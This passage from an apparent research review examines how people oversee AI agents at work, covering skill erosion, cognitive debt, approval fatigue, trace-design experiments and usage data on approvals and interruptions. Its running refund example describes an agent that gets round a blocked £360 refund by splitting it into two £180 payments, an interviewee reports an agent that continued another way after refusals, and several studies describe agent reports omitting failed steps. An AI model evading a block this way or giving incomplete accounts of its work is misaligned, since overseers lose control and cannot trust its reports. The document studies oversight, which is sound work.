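Some of this does not apply to office work. Issuing a refund requires no fine manual control, and an employee who has to step in usually has hours to look things up, not seconds. The argument about knowledge does apply, and field evidence from an accounting firm supports it.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of a firm of nearly 1,000 employees in northern Europe, and draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. The firm's accountants recorded how clients' buildings, machinery and other fixed assets lost value, a task with complicated tax rules. In 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. In 2015 it replaced the software with a general system that lacked these functions. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and found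 that they had forgotten how to do the work.

The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but gradually stopped checking them. One recalled pasting the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax office. The software could show how it had processed the data, but the accountants saw no reason to look and rarely did, so the function helped them little. The firm had also made one employee responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but that person left soon after the decision to drop the software.

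The software followed fixed rules, and the accountants said it worked. An agent that varies its steps gives people more reason to keep checking, and correcting its occasional mistakes might keep them in practice, but they would also need their knowledge more often. The researchers found the case by chance while asking about automation in general, so it shows that such a loss can happen in an office but not how common it is.

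### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Bainbridge wrote about individual operators. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies a similar concern to teams that build software with AI. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, and Storey adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the accumulated loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI agents need to work on the system safely.

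Storey's example is a student team whose progress stopped in week eight of a course because simple changes kept breaking things. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

The refund workflow could have all three debts. A badly written connector to the billing system would be technical debt. If nobody on the operations team could say how the agent handles duplicate charges, that would be cognitive debt. There would be intent debt if the manager introduced the £200 limit to catch fraud but wrote down only the number, because neither the builder nor an auditor could then tell whether two refunds of £180 defeat its purpose. Storey says that people should record their reasons when they make a decision, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible.

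Storey warns that having the agent write the missing documentation "substitutes the appearance of understanding for the real thing" and makes the debt harder to notice. Her article is an argument, supported by one classroom story and other people's research. One of the open questions she lists is whether teams need this understanding at all, since managers have always had to trust people whose work they don't follow in detail.

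In *Skills for the future software profession*, Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) report similar worries from two roundtables in Singapore and New York, each with about 30 to 40 researchers and practitioners. They describe organisations that turn parts of a workflow into agents without analysing the effect on the rest. They also warn that an organisation can lose the knowledge it needs to change or audit its software, even while the software keeps working. The article is a short summary and does not record how many participants held each view.

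*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) draws on a larger collection of practitioners' opinions. It reviews 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, of which 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors. The researchers screened 135 candidates for relevance, then scored those that remained for quality, including the writer's expertise and the evidence behind each claim.

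The practitioners say that a loss of understanding goes unnoticed while tests pass and features ship, and appears only when someone has to change or repair the system. One writes that a ten-minute fix turns into a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Another writes that when a senior engineer leaves, much of what they knew survives in notes, messages and other people's memories, while the knowledge built up in an AI session disappears when the session ends. A harness that keeps full traces would preserve some of that knowledge, though someone would still have to read the traces.

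Many of these 76 accounts do not independently confirm Storey's idea, because they respond to a blog post she published in February 2026. She is also one of the review's authors. The search required phrases such as "cognitive debt" or "loss of understanding", so it would have missed most people who use AI and see no problem. Tavantzis and colleagues do not count how often each theme occurs, because their sources cannot show how common an experience is.

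### Whether anything new has happened

Some practitioners reject the idea that AI causes cognitive debt. One source in the review calls it "a human problem that AI amplifies". Developers copied code they did not understand long before AI could write it. Storey herself accepts that no single person ever understood a whole large system. She says the team as a whole needs to understand enough of it. By that standard, an employee who doesn't know how the agent carried out a refund is in much the same position as a manager who never knew how her clerks did it.

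The history is correct, but the comparison with the manager leaves out that she could ask the clerk. Shared understanding works because each part belongs to someone and colleagues know who that is. Before the company used the agent, a person chose every step in a refund. Now the company can still find someone who knows the billing system and someone who knows the rules, but nobody chose to split the £360.

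The claim that AI amplifies poor practice is more useful, because it suggests a remedy. A company that writes down the reasons for its rules, keeps a full log and has someone read samples of it may understand its refunds better than one that relied on a single experienced clerk. But if refunds worked only because staff knew when to ignore the written procedure, an agent that follows the procedure will expose the gaps in it.

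### How developers oversee their agents

Interviews can show what people do when they are responsible for an agent's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All the developers used coding agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers and 12 of the developers work at Microsoft.

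They found four forms of oversight:

- **Control set beforehand:** developers write standing instructions, restrict what the agent may do and list things it must never delete.
- **Joint planning:** they draft a plan with the agent and divide the job into small pieces.
- **Live monitoring:** they watch the agent's actions and stop it if it goes wrong.
- **Later review:** they check the result and correct it or ask the agent to try again.

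The developers did most of their oversight before or after a run. They rarely watched an agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the work afterward, which was hard. One said of code that an agent had written, "my understanding of it is very surface level". Asking the agent to correct one mistake could mean reviewing everything again, since it might have changed other parts.

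Developers used four shortcuts to save effort. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it then did. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and outputs for anything odd. When the subject was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent, sometimes after checking that a second agent agreed. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

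Another developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Several participants were much more relaxed about prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex to review exhaustively, rather than as laziness.

The shortcuts look less safe for company tools. The agent's plan for Halden Cycles might well have been to refund both duplicates and email the customer. That plan would be accurate but would omit the blocked call, the split and the retry. A quick look at the billing entries would show two ordinary refunds of £180, and there are no tests for the work to pass. An operations employee is also likely to face unfamiliar work more often than a developer who reviews code. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced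 users to have more trouble, but they did not interview any.

One developer's remark closely fits the five-role comparison. Another team had set up the agent, and the developer could only guess that the same team had chosen the model. If a requester knows this much less than a builder even inside a technology company, the gap is probably wider between a billing department and its IT supplier.

The sample is small and comes mostly from one well-funded employer. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers follow those stages.

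### Permission decisions and approval fatigue

When an agent shows an approval prompt for a step, a person is supposed to understand that step. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners respond to such prompts. They interviewed 18 people in five countries between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

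The survey answers suggest that people pay less attention than they think. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Some said they skim requests (33.6%) or approve them by default (20.6%). A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

This decline in attention when people face many prompts is called approval fatigue. The interviews suggest that some people stop reading because the requests look familiar, while others get too many to read. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Deadlines make both problems worse. A long series of approvals may therefore be weak evidence of what a person wants, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat it as permission to approve similar requests automatically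 in future. Researchers would need usage records to measure how often people approve without reading, since few people could say accurately.

People check some prompts more carefully than others. About three-quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access. This is sensible for code, where most of an agent's steps are reading and searching. In billing or customer service, the job is usually to change something, such as paying a refund, closing a ticket or sending an email. A team lead who approves refunds all day sees only write actions, so the difference between reading and writing doesn't help her spot an unusual request. Developers can also often undo a change by restoring an earlier version of a file. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether an action is reversible, which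 would be even more useful for customer emails than for code.

One interviewee had an experience much like the blocked refund. After they refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and continued another way, and they could not tell whether the new approach complied with their refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that people need separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. The harness in the refund example blocked only a single action, so it did not stop the agent from splitting the £360.

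In the survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record or audit log, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overloaded with information. People may want a log mainly to consult when something goes wrong. The respondents volunteered, many through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be over-represented.

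### Evidence from outside software development

Interview and field studies of AI agents in finance, customer service or IT operations are hard to find. The accounting case is the closest to a billing department, but it predates language-model agents.

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent closer to ordinary office tools. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it in their chats, documents, meetings and bug trackers. The authors work at Google and some of them built the agent, but a separate group of researchers did the interviews and analysis. They interviewed 17 people in 11 teams. Eleven were software engineers, and most of the others were program managers or research scientists.

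The agent had access to a great deal of information but little understanding of how the teams used it. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it quoted old notes as fact and filled documents with comments about contradictions that were only differences from earlier versions. A participant said those comments took many developers away from their work one morning. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Everyone already knew to leave the vice-president out, so it would not have been in a manual for new colleagues. Process owners have this kind of knowledge and may never have written it down, a gap Storey calls intent debt.

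It was also unclear who was in charge of the agent. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people "telling them what they should be doing". If nine people can instruct the same agent, it may be hard to identify where responsibility for an action starts, even with a complete log. These problems would also affect a shared agent in customer service, though the study covered bug reports and meeting invitations, not payments.

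Other research has asked the people who build agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 in-depth interviews and 306 survey responses, and its cases include insurance claims, customer care and human resources. These settings are relevant here, but the builder is only one of the five people in the refund example, and the least likely to know what the claims staff no longer understand. Builders also have trouble following their agents. Researchers interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational organisation for *XAgen* (2025) and found that they had difficulty using current interfaces and logs effectively. One said that an agent "will basically keep doing it, even though nothing went right".

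Two studies of technical operations suggest what kind of account people find useful. In *OpsAgent* (2025), three on-call engineers rated an agent's reports on 150 randomly chosen incidents and gave them an average of 4.3 out of 5 for clarity, though these ratings do not show whether the engineers understood the incidents correctly. After deployment, the developers found that engineers often needed more than a diagnosis to trust it and act on it. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports that practitioners at Westermo valued the log evidence in an agent's report even when they rejected its diagnosis, but found detailed reasoning and internal tool information unnecessary or confusing. An employee checking a refund might similarly find the relevant ledger entries more useful than a long explanation, although this is a guess based on engineers' preferences.

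### How much understanding people lose

Interviews are good evidence of what people do, especially when they admit to something unflattering. A developer who admits to approving requests without reading them has little reason to make it up. People can also reliably report that they feel less in command of their work than before, but they are much worse at judging how much of that command they have lost.

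In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of respondents claimed to fully understand their agents' behaviour, while almost half of the people interviewed at length described their understanding as partial or non-existent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the samples differ and the survey offered fixed answers. But interviewees are invited to explain what an agent does, and trying to do so can show them that they can't. Even among the survey respondents, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents do what they claim.

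The accountants had no such doubts. One said she had "no worries whatsoever" while the software was running, although her skills were fading at the time. If the researchers had visited in 2012 and asked the staff whether they understood fixed-asset accounting, the staff would probably have said yes. Nobody had tested the accountants' knowledge in 2008, so the researchers could not establish how much the accountants had forgotten, even from the later interviews.

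Measuring the loss of understanding requires giving people a task, as comprehension experiments do, and a company can do something similar on a small scale. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommends checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file. An operations team could take one completed refund a month, hide the agent's self-report, and ask two people to work out from the log what happened and whether the customer received the right amount. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against judging individuals by such results, because people who fear a bad score will hide what they don't know.

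## Experiments with people: can they find an agent's errors?

In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave people an agent's work and measured how well they checked it. The agents browsed the web, wrote code or did research. None of them issued refunds or handled tickets, but an employee who checks a refund is in much the same position, with a result, a trace of how the agent reached it, and limited time.

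### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Users of Magentic-UI can edit its plan, watch the browser live, take over from the agent and approve irreversible actions. Its trace shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

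In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once, since people who use slow agents tend to do something else while they wait. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical faults. The rest went as follows:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
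| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These are failures of the person and agent together, because the person could step in at any point. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked generously, accepting whatever the agent had assumed when the participant had not specified a choice.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have found the error by looking at the cart, just as someone could check the billing ledger to see whether Halden Cycles received £360 or £540, but people have little reason to look when the trace already gives an answer.

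The most common error in the aquarium task, made in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct figure. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

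### Flowchart, citation and specification

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand for the second study. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information to judge. The full trace was still available alongside each display.

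- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions appear as boxes in order, and clicking on some of them opens a screenshot.
- **Citation:** a short text gives the answer and the reasons for it, with links from key phrases to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist shows the requirements that a correct answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made, such as that a museum member would not bring guests.

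| Display | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification but took more than two minutes longer. The percentages are weak evidence because the gap between 39% and 65% is only six answers. Each display also had its own three tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

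Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical", one wrote. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order, but not that it misread a figure on one of them. People also used the process to catch errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. Several felt lost with the specification because it showed so little of the process, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

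On average, participants liked the ordinary Magentic-UI trace least. But those who were also asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first because of its detail.

### Faster and surer, but no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the full trace on one screen and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark one whose status was unknown, and a red cross one the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new interface for the other four.

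The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual results spread around their average. For two separate groups of answers the formula is:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s, where J = 1 − 3 ÷ (4 × df − 1)

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and the old interface, s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and df is the number of answers minus two. J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences.

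When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence on a scale of 1 to 7 averaged 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the old. The difference of 1.18 is 0.88 standard deviations, based on a combined standard deviation of 1.34. With 11 answers in each group, the small-sample correction J is 0.96, which reduces the effect size to g = 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

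| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

(For accuracy, the researchers used a version of the formula for paired measurements.)

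The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from finding more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that they rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. Participants were more confident with the new interface, though they still missed 11 errors.

A study of 12 people is good for finding common problems. If a quarter of all users would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 12 will make it is 97%. Measuring the size of an effect is much harder. When each of 12 people tries both interfaces, the true difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't show whether the new interface helps people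 judge answers. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it.

The results for time and confidence also compare answers that the researchers sorted by outcome, so the people and tasks in each group may differ. Some participants contributed several answers, which the formula treats as independent. On its own, the 0.85 is a reason to run a larger experiment.

### The conflict between detail and summary

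These studies show that designers of traces have to trade completeness against ease of reading. A full list of steps includes the error, but it is hard to find among dozens of harmless entries. A summary is quick to read, but it can omit the step that went wrong and leave only steps that look sensible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of listing and summarising steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

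The Halden Cycles refund would produce the same problem. A flowchart might accurately show that the agent found the customer, listed the charges, refunded both duplicates and sent an email, but omit the timeout and the retry. A specification might include the requirement "refund each duplicate charge once" with a green tick beside it. The useful line would be under assumptions, where an employee who read "The first refund order for charge 7741 did not go through" would know to check the ledger.

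In these studies, however, the researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions themselves, following the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, it still got a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks added to people's false confidence. A working product would need software to write the list, and that software might miss the assumption about charge 7741.

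Participants also wanted to know which sources the agent had ignored, what it had looked for but not found, and what other routes it could have taken. Even a detailed list of completed actions does not include this information. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

### Letting people test the evidence

A designer can also keep the original evidence but show less of it. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages the answer depends on. It reopens them as live web pages, with the agent's filters and search terms in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one of their examples, an agent was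 asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in neighbouring Highland Park. The user can correct the location on the page and see the right results.

The selection is fairly accurate. About 80% of the pages it picked were relevant, and it found 86% of the relevant ones. The mistake could still be on a relevant page that it missed.

Fourteen people from a research university tested HANSEL against an ordinary chat answer with links to sources. Both included the step-by-step trace. Each person checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer for each, which is harder than saying whether the agent was right.

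| Outcome | Chat answer with links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 42 of 56 | 46 of 56 |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time for a correct submission | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gains in speed and confidence, but it could easily explain the difference in accuracy (p = 0.29). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same pattern with a different interface and different people, which makes it more believable. The extra confidence is less clearly misplaced here than in their study, because the confidence figures cover right and wrong submissions together, and people who have tested the evidence themselves may have good reason to feel surer.

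Screen recordings show that people without HANSEL often repeated the agent's work in their own browser, and one participant reproduced its sorting and filtering step by step. In the trials they got right, participants never left the interface in half the cases with HANSEL, but in only 2 of 42 with the chat answer. Some HANSEL users checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

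For company tools, the equivalent would be for the agent's report on its own work to open the real billing entries, with the same filters the agent used. This is feasible for look-ups, but a live page is less help in checking an email the agent has already sent.

### Errors that pass the checks

The web experiments used small samples and questions with short answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two it had a visible defect, so the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement or made the code fail on unusual input but still passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and edit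 the code and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, though some of that difference must be time spent repairing defects after finding them.

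Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true in a company, a billing administrator who has never used the agent may be a better checker than an employee who uses it every day. Success also varied by task, from 8% to 75%. The easiest was a billing task, in which the code had to combine approved, refunded and cancelled charges into a running total.

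Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, though it fits what is known about people's attention to reliable machines. The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the rise. A company could likewise tell its reviewers which errors they had missed.

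### Runs too long to watch

An agent that works for hours makes more choices than anyone can review one by one. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for anything from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found a mistake in how it had carried the plan out. Another found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. One faulty condition in the code ruined a third participant's experiment, and they caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

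Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which draws a run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, with a reason for each rejection. Users can also arrange the agent's output in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph of how items depend on each other.

To test Atlas, 14 researchers each supplied two questions of their own. The agent worked on each question for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a file viewer, with about 20 minutes for each. The median rating for how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Perceived workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it, on a 20-point scale. But three researchers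 found it easier to stay oriented in the ordinary workspace.

The chat transcript in the ordinary workspace also contained the rejected and postponed directions, but participants often did not notice them there.

These are ratings, and the web experiments show that people can feel much better informed without judging more accurately. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy. Their best evidence that Atlas improves understanding is one incident from a week-long trial with six of the participants. One of them got the impression from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset.

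A refund has fewer branches than a research project. Suh and colleagues expect that in procedural work, people will have more need to confirm that the agent met the requirements and to find exceptions. Still, a tree of the Halden Cycles run would show the blocked £360 refund as a closed branch beside the two £180 payments, which would make it easier to spot than as entry 4 in a table of 11.

### Understanding work that a model has done

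People may miss an agent's errors partly because they did not do the work themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small piece of Java code alone, wrote another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenter then inserted errors into both programs and into a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. Until then, participants did not know that the study was about comprehension, so they had no reason to memorise their code.

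| Code | Errors found | Average search time | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for task, order and experience. All three differences between rows in that column are statistically significant.

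This is direct evidence for one part of Storey's idea of cognitive debt, though for individuals, not teams. The debt was small. Using the model saved people about ten minutes of programming, but they later took half a minute longer to search for errors and missed, on average, about a third of an error more out of four. People also understood code they had written with the model far better than code they had never seen. People who used more of the model's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find errors.

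The experiment probably understates the loss from using an agent. The tasks were tiny, the search came soon after the programming, and participants had to copy each piece of code from the chat into the program themselves, whereas an agent makes the changes for them. Oertel and colleagues describe a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Students who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code and its purpose than those who used a chatbot. An employee who only types "refund the duplicate charges" is even less involved, so she may be more like someone who has never seen the code.

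People can judge how well they follow a piece of code more easily than they can judge whether it contains an error they have not noticed. This difference explains why two experiments seem to conflict. Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding on a five-point scale, and each extra point went with about 20% less time per error. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' confidence barely predicted their success. Dissanayake and colleagues also asked people how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point more thorough for the one they fixed. A manager would probably learn more by asking a reviewer what she checked than by asking whether she is confident.

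### Involving people before the agent finishes

There is little evidence that involving people earlier would help if they are poor at checking finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), as showing that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust, which means accepting an agent's correct results and rejecting its wrong ones. This is plausible, because people can't tell from a good plan how well the agent will carry it out. For example, no plan for the Halden Cycles refund could have mentioned the timeout. Joint planning, one of the forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers, therefore does not replace checking the result.

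*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of supervising an agent that operates a computer. The strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026). This is consistent with the experiments on interfaces, where the interfaces also did little to help people correct errors. If this holds for company tools, a firm gains more by limiting what the agent can attempt than by giving employees another chance to catch its errors. Such limits could include permission rules that users write themselves, the subject of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

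### What is different at work

Participants in the web experiments could often redo the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between their two interfaces, since people who repeat a search do not depend much on the trace. An employee can repeat a look-up, but she can't check a refund by issuing it again. She would have to check the ledger, and the person who asked for the refund may not have access to it.

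Participants also knew, or could easily guess, that they were looking for errors. Half the answers in the two web experiments were wrong, and the coding agent's first attempt was faulty in four of the six tasks. A useful agent at work would fail far less often. If an agent got 20 jobs in 1,000 wrong, and employees checked every job as quickly and accurately as participants in the third Magentic-UI study, they would spend about 60 hours, catch 11 errors and miss nine. In practice they would probably do worse, because they would seldom find an error and would start to skim.

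The experiments also put no customer's money at risk, and no participant had to explain a mistake to a manager, so people at work may take more care. But Zhang and colleagues point out that their participants may have checked more than usual because a researcher watched them throughout and had asked them for correct answers. Employees with other work to do have less time to check, and several participants in the Magentic-UI studies said they would not make the same effort in everyday life.

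The kind of error matters too. In the experiments on checking finished work, the errors were wrong answers or faults in code. The problem in the Halden Cycles run is the split refund, which readers can question only if they know the refund rule and notice that two entries are connected. None of the experiments measured how often people notice such a connection.

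## Usage records: how closely people supervise and what agents' reports leave out

Agent harnesses and vendors keep records of ordinary use of agents at work. Researchers can use these records to count how often people approve, interrupt or correct an agent, and to compare what an agent reported with what it did. This evidence differs from that of experiments, whose participants know they are being studied. Nearly all the published records come from coding.

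### Approvals and interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on records of whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude models.

At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

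Anthropic used a Claude model to classify whether a person was involved in each sampled tool call, based on the call and its context. The model classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this gap may arise because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because experienced users may set more of the complex tasks. Both percentages are upper bounds, because a manual check by Anthropic showed that the model's "no involvement" labels were nearly always right but its "involvement" labels were sometimes wrong.

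### Closer watching or less checking

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a shift to what it calls active monitoring, in which experienced users stop approving each step, let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Another interpretation is that people check less as they get used to the agent. More automatic approval is consistent with both, so Anthropic's interpretation depends on the data about interruptions.

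That case is weaker than it looks, because interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if people intervened exactly as often as before. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic partly acknowledges this when it says that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve actions in advance. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

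Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the user was following the work. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and users could have made these out of impatience without reading anything.

People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 before Anthropic published them in February had averaged about five sessions a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

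Better data could separate the two interpretations. Anthropic could follow the same users over time and count refusals and interruptions together. It could also check how often users stopped a harmful action before it took effect. The most direct test would be to plant known errors in the agent's work for both new and experienced users. Experienced users should catch at least as many errors as beginners if they monitor actively, and fewer if they have merely stopped checking.

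*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial comparison with data from outside Anthropic. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months. This does not contradict Anthropic's figures, which rise with each user's experience rather than with calendar time. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Most supervision in these records therefore came after the agent had stopped, as it did among the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed.

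Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of the lines the agent produced survived when it wrote virtually all the code that a developer saved to the project, compared with 55.9% when the developer and the agent shared the writing. They point out that the higher figure may reflect better code or less scrutiny, which is the same ambiguity Anthropic faces.

### A test with planted commands

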